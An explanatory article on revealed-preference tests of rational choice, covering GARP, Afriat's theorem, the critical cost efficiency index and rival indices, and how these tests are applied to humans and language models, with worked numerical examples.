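# Revealed-preference rationality tests of human and language-model choices

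## What the test asks of a set of choices

Revealed-preference tests, which come from economics, check whether an agent's choices could all have come from picking the best available option according to one fixed ranking. They use a record of what the agent picked on each occasion and what else it could have picked. Economists express such a ranking as a utility function, which gives every option a number, with higher numbers for better options. The tests need no information about what the agent thought or felt, so researchers have been able to run them on adults, children, rats, monkeys and nematode worms, and since 2023 on language models.

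### Bundles, budgets and choices

The standard setting is shopping. A bundle is a combination of quantities of two or more goods, such as three bags of crisps and two boxes of juice, written (3, 2). Prices and income determine the budget set, which contains every bundle the agent can afford. With two goods, the budget set is a triangle. Its sloping edge, the budget line, contains the bundles that cost the agent's whole income. Relative prices determine the slope of this line.

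When an agent buys one bundle, economists say that it is revealed preferred to every other bundle in the budget set. If a rejected bundle cost less than the chosen one, the preference is strict, because the agent could have bought the rejected bundle plus a little more of something and still turned it down.

Suppose an agent has 8 to spend. Crisps cost 1 a bag and juice costs 2 a box, and the agent buys 2 bags and 3 boxes, written (2, 3), for 8. Later crisps cost 2 and juice costs 1, and it buys (3, 2), again for 8. At the earlier prices (3, 2) would have cost only 7, so the first choice revealed a strict preference for (2, 3). At the later prices (2, 3) would have cost only 7, so the second choice revealed a strict preference for (3, 2). A utility function rationalizes the choices if it gives each chosen bundle the highest utility among those affordable at the time. No utility function can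 do so here, because it would have to rank each bundle above the other. *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry), an experiment on schoolchildren and students, uses these two bundles to explain how a test can reject rational choice.

### From the weak axiom to GARP

Early utility theory rested on feelings of pleasure and pain, which nobody could observe. *The Road to Rationalization* (Hands) recounts that Paul Samuelson's 1938 approach was originally meant to move the theory of consumer choice away from mental states altogether. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), Samuelson complained that the older theory had been sinking into the empty formula "people do what they do". He wanted to know what observable facts about prices and purchases could prove the theory wrong, and realized during an argument with one of his teachers that two purchases at two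 sets of prices can be enough. The shopper above violates his weak axiom of revealed preference, which states that if one bundle is revealed preferred to another, the other is never revealed preferred to it.

The weak axiom is enough to test whether an agent's choices are consistent when there are two goods, but with three, the choices can form a cycle of preferences even if no two of them contradict each other. The table gives an example in which the agent always has 4 to spend.

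| Prices | Cost of A = (1, 0, 1) | Cost of B = (1, 1, 0) | Cost of C = (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 4 (bought) | 3 | 5 |
| (3, 1, 2) | 5 | 4 (bought) | 3 |
| (2, 3, 1) | 3 | 5 | 4 (bought) |

The agent buys A when B is cheaper, B when C is cheaper, and C when A is cheaper. Any two rows satisfy the weak axiom, because the agent could not afford one of the two bundles when it bought the other. Together, the three rows rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

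Samuelson suspected that banning such longer cycles would close the gap, but he could not prove it, even with help from leading mathematicians, and he left the conjecture out of the published paper. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950. His strong axiom rules out cycles of any length. How much it adds to the weak axiom in practice depends on the prices. *Transitivity of preferences* identifies which sets of prices allow the two axioms to give different results. For a finite list of budgets, this can be determined by examining the prices three at a time.

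Both men assumed that the economist knows what the consumer would buy at every possible price, but real records are short. Sydney Afriat considered a finite list of purchases in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a discussion paper (Afriat 1964) that appeared in a journal in 1967. His condition was known as cyclical consistency. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, gave an equivalent condition its current name, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), and showed how to test it without assuming a particular formula for utility.

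GARP requires that if bundle A is revealed preferred to bundle B, directly or through a chain of choices, then the agent never chose B when A cost strictly less. In symbols, the choices are numbered 1 to T, pₜ is the vector of prices at choice t, xₜ is the bundle bought, and pₜ·x is the cost of any bundle x at those prices.

- xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ.
- xₜ R xₛ if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ directly or through a chain of direct comparisons.
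- GARP: whenever xₜ R xₛ, it must be that pₛ·xₛ ≤ pₛ·xₜ.

GARP is slightly more lenient than the strong axiom because it allows ties. An agent that buys (4, 4) once and (5, 3) once, both times at prices (1, 1) with income 8, violates the strong axiom but not GARP. Both bundles cost exactly 8, so the agent may like them equally.

### Afriat's theorem

A finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP exactly when a continuous, increasing, concave utility function rationalizes it. (Concave means, roughly, that a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either.) This is Afriat's theorem. A set of linear inequalities connects its two halves. The choices satisfy GARP if and only if one can find, for each choice t, a number Uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that for every pair of choices t and s

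Uₛ − Uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, read Uₜ as the utility of the bundle bought at choice t and λₜ as the utility of one more unit of money at that point. Under the inequality, the utility of xₛ can then exceed that of xₜ by at most its extra cost at the prices of choice t, multiplied by λₜ. In the crisps-and-juice example, each bundle costs 1 less than the other at the prices where the other was bought, so the inequalities become U₂ − U₁ ≤ −λ₁ and U₁ − U₂ ≤ −λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which no positive λ₁ and λ₂ satisfy.

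An agent that maximizes a utility function must satisfy GARP. If it bought xₜ when it could afford xₛ, then xₜ has at least as much utility as xₛ, and the same holds along any chain of such choices. Now suppose xₜ was strictly cheaper than xₛ on the day the agent bought xₛ. Then it could have afforded something slightly better than xₜ, and therefore better than xₛ, so it was not maximizing utility that day.

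The converse is harder to prove, and Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, call it surprising. In the simple case where no two chosen bundles cost exactly the same at the prices of either choice, some chosen bundle must be cheaper, at the prices at which the agent bought it, than every other chosen bundle. Otherwise one could keep stepping from each choice to a cheaper chosen bundle, and because the list is finite, a bundle would eventually repeat, forming a cycle that violates GARP. One can set this cheapest bundle aside and solve the inequalities for the remaining choices, which is a smaller problem of the same kind. One can then add the bundle back with a utility number low enough, and a λ large enough, to satisfy the inequalities that involve it. This last step can fail when there are exact ties, because a cost difference of zero stays zero however large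 λ becomes. The paper's two proofs also cover ties.

Once the numbers exist, a utility function follows from them:

u(x) = the smallest, over all choices t, of Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

Each of these expressions rises at a constant rate with the quantity of every good, so their minimum, u, is continuous, increasing and concave. The inequalities guarantee that u(xₜ) equals Uₜ. Any other bundle the agent could afford at choice t costs no more than xₜ, so the expression for choice t is at most Uₜ at that bundle. Since u is never greater than that expression, u is also at most Uₜ there, which means the agent bought the bundle with the highest utility it could afford.

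If some utility function rationalizes the purchases, and under it some small change always makes the agent better off, then a concave utility function also rationalizes them. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, count this among the odder features of the result. It means that purchases from ordinary straight-line budgets can never show that an agent's preferences don't fit a concave utility function.

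The constructed function is one of many that fit the choices. Suppose the shopper had bought (4, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 4) at prices (2, 1), spending 8 each time. Each bundle would have cost 10 at the other prices, so the choices don't show which one the shopper prefers. With both λs equal to 1, the inequalities hold whether U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0 or U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. For this reason, Fostel and colleagues warn against reading much into the constructed utilities. Whether any such function amounts to a goal is a further question.

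### Checking a list of choices

Nobody has to search for a utility function by hand. Varian's procedure works on the purchases directly.

1. For every pair of choices, work out what xₛ would have cost at the prices of choice t. If it cost no more than xₜ, record that xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ.
2. Close the record under chains: wherever it has xₜ over xᵣ and xᵣ over xₛ, add xₜ over xₛ, and carry on until there is nothing left to add.
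3. For every recorded pair, xₜ over xₛ, check whether xₜ was strictly cheaper than xₛ when the agent bought xₛ. Any such reversal is a violation. If there is none, the choices satisfy GARP.

For the table above, step 1 records A over B, B over C and C over A. Step 2 adds A over C, through B. Step 3 finds the reversal, since A cost 3 when the agent paid 4 for C. The number of possible cycles grows exponentially with the number of choices, but the number of operations in this procedure is proportional to the cube of the number of choices. For 108 choices that is about 1.3 million, which a computer can do quickly. The test result is pass or fail, and experimenters usually add an index of how serious the violations are, such as the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI).

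### What the test takes for granted

The test needs the assumption that more is better, or at least that the agent is never fully satisfied. Without it, a utility function that gives every bundle the same number would rationalize any choices. Harbaugh and colleagues point out that the assumption has to be stronger when the agent picks from a short list, because a bundle with slightly more than the rejected one may not be on the list. They therefore assume that extra units of either good always make a bundle better, and they look for a listed alternative that contains everything in the rejected bundle and more. In the crisps-and-juice example, (4, 2) was available when the agent took (2, 3), and (4, 2) is better than (3, 2). Similarly, (2, 4) was available when the agent took (3, 2), and (2, 4) is better than (2, 3).

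Tastes must also stay fixed while the test runs. Someone who prefers juice in July and crisps in December can produce a cycle without choosing badly. This is a persistent problem for studies that follow shoppers over months. With a language model, the corresponding worry is that its answers may not belong to one agent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests giving the model a single role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role.

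Finally, the choice must depend only on the bundles. Harbaugh and colleagues always listed bundles from most juice to least, to make the page easier for the children to follow. A child who circled the top line every time would have passed, because always choosing the most juice is consistent with a stable preference. If the experimenters had shuffled the lists, the same habit would probably have produced violations. A failed test therefore shows that a stable utility function over bundles did not generate the choices, but it does not show which of these assumptions failed.

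### The usual experiment

Most experiments aim to make these assumptions reasonable by collecting all the choices in one sitting. The experimenter shows the participant a series of budgets whose lines cross. If one line lay wholly inside another and the participant spent all their income, the bundle chosen from the larger budget would not be affordable in the smaller one, so the two choices could not conflict.

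Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019), in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, used a common version of the test while scanning participants' brains. Each participant saw 108 budget lines, with slopes and incomes that varied at random, and picked a point on each. Each point represented a number of tokens in account X and a number in account Y. At the end, the experimenters drew one trial and one account at random and paid out the tokens the participant had put in that account on that trial. The two "goods" were therefore payments under two equally likely outcomes. In the study by Harbaugh and colleagues, children and students circled bundles of crisps and juice on printed pages and took home the bundle they had circled on one of the pages.

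Participants have a reason to take each budget seriously because any of them may be the one that counts. Since only one counts, they don't have to worry about accumulating too many crisps across budgets. The method relies on participants treating each budget separately, so that what they pick from one does not depend on what the others offer.

### Why cycles matter

Economists object to cyclic preferences because no utility function fits them, so standard economic models do not describe an agent who has them. Philosophers also use the money-pump argument, according to which cyclic preferences are irrational because they make an agent exploitable. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014) traces the argument to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes about a Mr. S., whose preferences among academic posts run in a circle. In the version in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*,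 a dean charges a professor for each swap to a contract the professor likes better, until the professor holds the original contract again and is $60 poorer. A trader could exploit the shopper with crisps and juice in a similar way. The trader would buy (3, 2) for 7 at prices (1, 2) and sell it to the shopper for 8 at prices (2, 1), then buy (2, 3) for 7 at prices (2, 1) and sell it for 8 at prices (1, 2), making 2 on each round. Andrews cites work by Chadwick and colleagues (2025) in which intransitive preferences made language models directly exploitable by such trades. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* sets out the usual objection, that an agent with any foresight will see what is coming and refuse to trade, and presents a modified pump designed to work anyway. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) questions whether being exploitable proves irrationality, and points out that a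 resolute chooser, who settles on a plan and keeps to it, cannot be exploited. A GARP violation is thus firm evidence against a single stable utility function, but much weaker evidence that the agent would lose money to someone who noticed the violation.

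## Scoring violations and comparing them with chance

A single violation is enough to fail GARP, and people who make many choices nearly always commit at least one. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) examined how 154 people divided money among three assets at widely varying prices, and only 20 of them were perfectly consistent. A pass-or-fail result does not distinguish the other 134 from someone choosing at random, so economists also score the violations and calculate how an agent choosing at random would have done on the same budgets.

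### The critical cost efficiency index

Afriat proposed the most widely used index, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), in the early 1970s. It measures how far the economist must weaken the conclusions drawn from each choice before the contradictions disappear. At an efficiency level of 0.9, an agent that pays 8 for a bundle reveals a preference for it only over bundles that cost 7.2 or less, rather than over everything that cost up to 8. *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* (Varian, 1990) describes the difference as a margin of error, so if the rejected bundle was only 5% cheaper, the economist does not conclude that the agent liked it less.

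In symbols, xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ at level e if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e pₜ·xₜ, and the rest of GARP stays as before, with the strict comparisons scaled down by e in the same way. As e falls from 1 to 0, comparisons drop out, and at 0 there is nothing left to conflict. The CCEI is the largest e at which the choices pass. (Strictly it is a supremum, because there may be no largest value.)

A shopper with 8 to spend bought (2, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 2) at prices (2, 1). Each time, the other bundle would have cost 7. The two preferences conflict as long as 8e is more than 7, so the CCEI is 7/8, or 0.875. A computer can find this value by testing e = 1, which fails, then 0.5 and 0.75, which pass, and continuing to halve the remaining interval. Ten tests locate the CCEI to within about a thousandth.

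*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives the exact meaning of a CCEI score. If the CCEI is 0.95, some utility function ranks every chosen bundle at least as high as any bundle that was more than 5% cheaper. The paper also interprets the score in terms of cost. If the CCEI is 0.9, there is a utility function under which the agent could not have saved materially more than 10% on any purchase and still reached the same utility. Under every well-behaved utility function, it could have saved 10%, or as near to 10% as one likes, on at least one purchase.

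### Other ways of measuring the errors

The CCEI is one number for the whole record, so it does not show which choices cause the inconsistency. Varian's index allows a separate efficiency level eₜ for each budget and uses the set of levels closest to 1, found for instance by minimizing the sum of (1 − eₜ)². *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (Varian, 1990) applied a simpler version to 38 long-term hospital patients, who spent tokens on goods such as cigarettes and milk over seven weeks while the prices changed. The least consistent patient had a CCEI of 0.81. That patient's separate levels were 0.81 for the fifth week, 0.99 for the sixth and 1 for all the others, so nearly all of the inconsistency came from the fifth week.

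The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with one another. It ignores the size of violations. Varian objects that it discards a choice that violates GARP slightly just as it discards one that violates it grossly.

Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, introduced the money pump index (MPI) in 2011 for supermarket records, in which most violations turned out to be small. It is the profit a trader could make from a cycle of choices, divided by what the agent spent on them. For a cycle x₁, x₂, …, xₙ that returns to x₁,

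MPI = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₙ·xₙ].

The shopper loses 1 on each of two purchases and spends 16 in total, so the MPI is 2/16, or 0.125. When an agent has many cycles, each has its own MPI, and Echenique and colleagues report the mean or the median.

Dean and Martin (2016) introduced the minimum cost index in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*. To compute it, the economist deletes individual comparisons until no cycle remains. Deleting "xₜ over xₛ" costs pₜ·(xₜ − xₛ), the money the agent gave up by not taking the cheaper bundle, and the index is the lowest possible total as a share of all spending. For the shopper, deleting one comparison is enough, at a cost of 1 out of 16, or 0.0625. Dean and Martin designed the index to respond to both the number and the severity of violations. If a record of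 twenty purchases at 8 each contains one contradictory pair like the shopper's, the index is 1/160. If it contains ten such pairs and no other conflicts, the index is 10/160, while the CCEI is 0.875 in both cases.

Apesteguia and Ballester's swaps index, from *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (2015), does not use prices. It counts the better options the agent passed over in each choice, using the ranking that makes the total smallest. Suppose the shopper can buy only whole bags and boxes and prefers more to less. If (2, 3) was the best bundle in the first budget, it is better than (3, 2), and so is (2, 4), which contains more than (2, 3). The shopper therefore passed over at least these two better bundles when choosing (3, 2) from the second budget. That makes two swaps, and no other ranking gives fewer.

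Now change the second purchase from (3, 2) to (4, 0), which also costs 8 at prices (2, 1).

| Index | What makes an error large | Second choice (3, 2) | Second choice (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI (1 is best) | Every budget needs a deep cut to remove the conflict | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Varian's index, as a sum of squares (0 is best) | Particular budgets need deep cuts | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| Houtman–Maks (1 is best) | Many choices have to go | 0.5 | 0.5 |
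| MPI (0 is best) | A trader could extract a large share of spending | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Minimum cost index (0 is best) | The cheapest repair is expensive | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Swaps (0 is best) | The agent passed over many better options | 2 | 2 |

Only the MPI changes. At the first prices (4, 0) costs just 4, so the shopper who paid 8 for (2, 3) spent 4 more than necessary to buy (4, 0), up from 1 before. At the second prices (2, 3) still costs 7 against the 8 that the shopper paid, a gap of 1. The trader collects both gaps, so the MPI is 5/16. The CCEI stays at 7/8 because erasing one of the two comparisons removes the conflict, and the second is still the easier one to erase. Echenique and colleagues describe the CCEI as breaking a cycle at its weakest link, after which the other links don't affect the score. In this example, Varian's index and the minimum cost index also depend only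 on the weakest link.

Whether the shopper who chose (4, 0) made a bigger mistake depends on what one wants to measure. The first purchase now shows a much more decisive preference, and the second goes against it. The MPI is more useful for assessing how exploitable the shopper is, while the CCEI is better for assessing how much slack is needed to describe the choices as utility-maximizing.

A trader who knows the whole record can profit even more by reordering all the purchases at once. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, call the greatest possible profit the total money pump. They prove that it equals the amount the agent overpaid for the total utility of its purchases, under the utility function that makes this overpayment smallest. This standard is stricter than GARP. In an example from Polisson and Quah, someone buys (1, 1) at prices (1,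 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). These purchases satisfy GARP, but the buyer spent 10 and would have spent only 8 by buying the larger bundle when prices were low. The stricter standard counts the extra 2 as an error, which seems harsh if the larger purchase was for a feast day.

Ease of computation has also influenced which indices people use. With 26 shopping periods, Echenique and colleagues count about 4 × 10²⁵ potential cycles. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues, 2013), a comment on the original paper, shows that finding the mean or median MPI is computationally hard and impractical for large records. *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test* (Shiozawa, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion about the minimum cost index. The CCEI needs only a few GARP checks, which Polisson and Quah consider the main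 reason for its popularity.

### Is a lower CCEI a higher degree of irrationality?

*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) disputes the claims, common in other studies, that an agent with a CCEI of 0.8 wastes 20% of its income and is less rational than an agent with a CCEI of 0.9.

Waste means that the agent could have had the same thing for less. Echenique argues that the "same thing" cannot be utility in the ordinary sense, because no utility function fits the choices. It cannot be the same bundles either, because the CCEI's shortfall from 1 doesn't match what the agent could have saved on them. In one of Echenique's examples, an agent spends 1 on each of two purchases and has a CCEI of 0.8, a shortfall of 20%, but it would have saved 35% if it had bought each bundle at the other's prices. Similarly, the second shopper in the table has a CCEI of 0.875,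 a shortfall of 12.5%, but could have saved 31%.

Echenique argues against using the CCEI to compare agents by imagining consumers with two personalities, Jekyll and Hyde, each with stable tastes. Alice shops as Hyde in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between the two. Alice's Jekyll and Hyde have the same tastes as Bob's, and both consumers face the same prices, so Alice is clearly closer to having one set of preferences. Yet both have a CCEI of 0.8, because a single clash between Jekyll and Hyde determines the score and further clashes of the same size do not lower it. The Houtman–Maks index does separate them, since removing one of Alice's ten choices leaves a consistent record, while five of Bob's must be removed.

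In another example the order is reversed. There are four goods, each of two personalities makes one purchase, and a parameter θ moves their tastes apart. As θ rises from 0 towards 1/2, the distance between the shares of income they spend on each good grows from 1 to about 1.41, yet the CCEI rises from about 0.42 to 0.5. Echenique admits that this measure of distance is arbitrary. The comparison of Alice and Bob does not depend on it, and seems the more damaging of the two examples.

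Echenique also warns against treating equal differences in the CCEI as equal differences in rationality. A rise from 0.5 to 0.55 may reflect a very different change in behaviour from a rise from 0.8 to 0.85, which makes it harder to interpret the many studies that regress the CCEI on income or education. And since the score depends on the worst conflict in the record, one odd choice can lower it. Echenique recommends reporting several indices side by side.

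Polisson and Quah reply that they see no difficulty in interpreting the CCEI, provided one states the cost interpretation exactly. Echenique recommends their wording. The looser language is still in dispute and still in use. Dembo and colleagues, who include Polisson and Quah, write of a decision maker leaving "up to" a fraction of the budget on the table. The "up to" matters because the CCEI limits the loss on each purchase and is not an average.

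Dziewulski (2018), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, gives the CCEI a psychological interpretation. People cannot tell two weights or two sounds apart unless the ratio between them is large enough. Dziewulski supposes that the same is true of bundles: the agent has a stable underlying ranking, but is sure to notice an improvement only when a bundle grows by some factor λ. The agent then chooses a bundle that no other available bundle noticeably beats. The smallest λ that can explain the choices is 1 divided by the CCEI. For the shopper it is 8/7, so a bundle would have to grow by about 14% before the shopper was certain to notice the difference.

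In the 2018 version of the paper, Dziewulski says the CCEI has an appealing economic interpretation as wasted wealth, but the published version opens by acknowledging that the index is ad hoc and lacks one. The theorem shows that poor discrimination between similar options could have produced any particular score, which is a natural explanation for an agent that makes small errors between such options. But an agent that switches between two sets of preferences, like Jekyll and Hyde, can produce the same score while telling all the options apart, so a CCEI cannot by itself show that poor discrimination caused the violations.

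### A perfect score despite a violation

The CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose a shopper with a budget of 9 buys (1, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 3) at prices (2, 1). At the first prices, (3, 3) would also have cost exactly 9, so the shopper weakly prefers (1, 4). At the second prices, (1, 4) would have cost only 6, so the shopper strictly prefers (3, 3), which violates GARP. Because the first comparison is an exact tie, any cut in the budget, however small, removes it. The choices therefore pass at every e below 1, and the CCEI is 1. The MPI is 3/18, or 0.167. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three choices in which the CCEI is 1 and the MPI can be arbitrarily close to 1.

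Andrews, who proposes using 1 − CCEI as a penalty in training language models, gives conditions under which this cannot happen, except with probability zero:

- The experimenter draws the prices for each choice independently, from a continuous distribution.
- Income is fixed, or does not depend on the prices.
- The agent spends its whole budget.
- Each choice depends only on the prices and income of that round.

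The flaw requires some bundle to cost exactly the whole budget at another round's prices. For a given bundle, only a thin slice of the possible prices produces such a tie, and a continuous random draw has zero probability of landing there. In practice, the experimenter has to watch for rounding, because whole-number prices or short lists of bundles make ties possible again, as in the example above. An agent that adjusts its answers to what it saw in earlier rounds also does not meet the conditions.

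Lanier and Quah, in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024), show that many standard indices have this defect: a perfect score does not guarantee that a well-behaved utility function fits the choices. They still call these indices "essentially accurate", a term they define precisely. The MPI avoids this defect, but Andrews points out another, which is that it can jump. If the shopper with 9 to spend had bought (2.99, 3.02) instead of (3, 3), that bundle would have cost 9.03 at the first prices, slightly over budget. This small change would remove the violation and reduce the MPI from 0.167 to 0, while the CCEI would stay at 1. Andrews prefers the CCEI for training a model, where small changes in behaviour should produce small changes in the penalty.

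### Where the 0.95 cut-off comes from

Many researchers treat a CCEI of at least 0.95 as close enough to rational, a threshold that goes back to Varian. *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* mostly argues against judging rationality by statistical significance. Nobody optimizes exactly, Varian reasons, so with enough data one can always reject the hypothesis that they do. He finds it more useful to know whether the departure is large in economic terms. What counts as large depends on the problem, but he suggests in a footnote that 5%, the "magic number" of significance tests, is probably a reasonable choice. In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, he adopts a 95% efficiency level "perhaps for sentimental reasons".

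The cut-off therefore uses a familiar number from statistics without the reasoning behind it. A 5% significance level limits how often chance alone produces a false alarm, but a CCEI cut-off of 0.95 doesn't limit how often random choices pass. On the shopper's two budgets, an agent picking points at random would score at least 0.95 about 91% of the time.

### How often a random chooser passes

The power of a test is the chance that it detects an agent that is not maximizing anything. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed estimating this power by simulating an agent that chooses at random from each budget and counting how often the agent violates GARP.

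For the shopper with 8 to spend, the two budget lines cross at (8/3, 8/3). Bundles on the first line with less than 8/3 bags of crisps, which make up one third of the line, would also have been affordable at the second prices. Likewise, the third of the second line with less than 8/3 boxes of juice would have been affordable at the first prices. The shopper violates GARP only if both choices fall in these thirds. If it picks each point uniformly at random, the probability of a violation is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9.

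Eight out of nine random choosers therefore pass, and the average CCEI of random choosers, including those who fail, is about 0.98. A high CCEI shows very little unless the researcher also reports the score of a random chooser on the same budgets.

Random choice is easier to detect when the shopper makes more choices. If the shopper faces each of the two budgets ten times and picks at random each time, the probability of a GARP violation is about 97%, since one choice in the wrong third of each line is enough. Detection is harder when the budget lines cross near one end, because few bundles could then produce a conflict.

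The result also depends on what "random" means. If the shopper can buy only whole bags and boxes, each line offers five bundles, two of which fall in the dangerous part, so the chance of a violation is 4 in 25, not 1 in 9. Echenique identifies a deeper weakness in the random benchmark. Two designs can have equal power against a random chooser but very unequal power against someone whose tastes change. Suppose there are three goods, and in each round one is cheap and the other two are expensive. A random chooser does equally well whichever two goods are the cheap ones in a pair of rounds, because the budgets differ only in the labels of the goods. But for a consumer who switches from Hyde's tastes to Jekyll's, one such pair of budgets gives a CCEI of about 0.2 and another gives no violation.

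Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success combines the result of a test with its difficulty. Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford applied it to revealed preference in 2011. Their score is the pass rate minus the share of all possible choices that would have passed. For a single agent the pass rate is 1 or 0, so the score lies between −1 and 1. In the two-budget example, 8/9 of the possible choices pass, so a shopper who satisfies GARP scores 1 − 8/9, or 0.11, and one who violates it scores −0.89. Because the test is so easy, passing it is weak evidence that the agent maximizes utility, while failing it is strong evidence against that idea. On budgets that nearly every random chooser fails, a pass would score close to 1 and a fail close to 0.

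### Random choice as the null hypothesis

Statistical tests start from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and give it up only if the evidence is strong enough. Echenique and colleagues take rationality as the default. They suppose that a rational shopper's records contain small errors in the prices, and ask whether such errors could account for the money pump. With two purchases, and assuming that an extra unit of money was worth the same to the shopper both times, a rational shopper's true prices q₁ and q₂ must satisfy

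(q₁ − q₂)·(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0.

Any apparent profit for the trader must then come from the price errors. If these errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the profit is no greater than a normal variable with mean zero and variance 2‖x₁ − x₂‖²σ², with negative values set to zero. For the original shopper, that variable's standard deviation is 2σ before negative values are set to zero, so the observed profit of 2 is significant at the 5% level only if σ is below about 0.6. Since the true profit is smaller than the bound, the test rejects rationality too rarely, as Echenique and colleagues acknowledge. When it fails to reject, the shopper may be rational or the data may be poor.

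Laurens Cherchye, Thomas Demuynck, Bram De Rock and Joshua Lanier reverse the default in a paper subtitled *Shifting the Burden of Proof*. Their null hypothesis is that the agent chooses at random, and the agent has to earn the description "approximately rational". Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applies a close variant to language models and explains the procedure:

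1. Calculate a consistency index, such as the CCEI, for the real choices.
2. Build a large number of artificial records by randomizing the choices over the same sets of options, and calculate the index for each.
3. Compare. The agent passes at the 5% level if its index exceeds those of 95% of the artificial records.

Comparing the agent's score with chance gives the CCEI the benchmark it lacks. The agent has to score better than random choices on the same budgets, rather than reach a fixed score, so an easy set of budgets no longer makes it look more consistent than it is. An imperfect score can pass if random choices score much worse.

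A permutation test makes the artificial records by reshuffling the agent's own behaviour, for example by reassigning its spending shares among the budgets. The original shopper spent 25% of its income on crisps at the first prices and 75% at the second. With the shares exchanged, it would have bought (6, 1) and then (1, 6). Each of these bundles costs 13 at the other prices, which is more than the shopper's income, so there is no conflict and the CCEI is 1. The real record, at 0.875, does worse than its only rearrangement. However, two choices can never produce a significant result because they have only two possible orders, whereas seven choices have 5,040.

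Reshuffling keeps the agent's general habits and breaks only the link between its choices and the prices. An agent that always spends half its income on each good has the same record after any reshuffling of its shares, so the test cannot distinguish it from chance, even though it satisfies GARP perfectly. If the artificial choices are instead drawn afresh from the budgets, as in Seror's variant, the same agent would pass easily on a demanding set of budgets. Passing either version rules out only random choice. An agent with a CCEI of 0.8 may be far from random and still far from maximizing any single utility function.

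### What two goods leave untested

Most experiments use two goods because participants can then pick a point on a line. The drawback is that these experiments can't test longer cycles separately, because with two goods the weak axiom already catches every inconsistency. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, credit this result to Hugh Rose (1958).

To see why, suppose that three choices formed a circle, A over B, B over C and C over A, and that no two contradicted each other directly. Let B be the bundle whose amount of crisps is between those of the other two. When the agent bought C, it could afford A, so it could also afford every mixture of A and C. It could not afford B, since otherwise the choices of B and C would contradict each other. On a graph, B must therefore lie above the straight line from A to C. When the agent bought A, it could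 not afford C, since otherwise those two choices would contradict each other. A was on the edge of that budget, so the whole line from A to C lay on or beyond the edge. B lies above that line, so the agent could not afford B either. But it can only have revealed a preference for A over B if it could afford B, so the circle is impossible.

A case like the three-good shopper in the earlier table therefore cannot occur in a two-good experiment. A perfect score in such an experiment shows that no two choices conflict, and the geometry of two goods then guarantees consistency over longer chains. The score is therefore weak evidence that the agent would avoid cycles when choosing among three or more goods. The choice of index also matters less with two goods, because the CCEI and the MPI are more likely to disagree on long cycles, as Echenique and colleagues found.

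### Simple rules that always pass

An agent can also score 1 without comparing any bundles, for example by always spending half its income on each good. The shopper with 8 to spend would then buy (4, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 4) at prices (2, 1). At any prices, this rule picks the affordable bundle with the largest product of the two quantities, so it can never violate GARP. A participant who clicks on the middle of every budget line, perhaps out of boredom, follows this rule.

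A shopper who spends the whole budget on the cheaper good also passes the test. The shopper buys (8, 0) and then (0, 8), which maximizes the total number of items. A shopper who buys only juice, whatever it costs, passes too. Each of these rules fits in one line of computer code and passes however many budgets the experimenter adds. High power doesn't help, because power measures the chance of catching a random chooser, and these agents follow fixed rules.

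A simple rule can also score badly. An agent that spends everything on the more expensive good buys (0, 4) and then (4, 0). Each bundle costs 4 at the other budget's prices, so the CCEI is 0.5, the lowest score possible on these two budgets. The MPI is also 0.5. An agent that tries to buy only the cheaper good but swaps the two prices can therefore get the worst score instead of a perfect one.

Researchers can set stricter tests when they know more about the options. If two accounts are equally likely to pay out, it makes no sense to put all the money in account X when account Y is cheaper. Someone who always chose X would satisfy GARP, but would do badly on the other CCEI-type scores that Dembo and colleagues calculate, which require the utility function to treat equally likely outcomes alike. Someone following either of the other two rules would pass even the strictest of these, a test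 of expected utility, because spending equally on both accounts maximizes the expected logarithm of the payment and putting everything in the cheaper one maximizes the expected payment.

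## Adults in laboratories, national surveys and supermarkets

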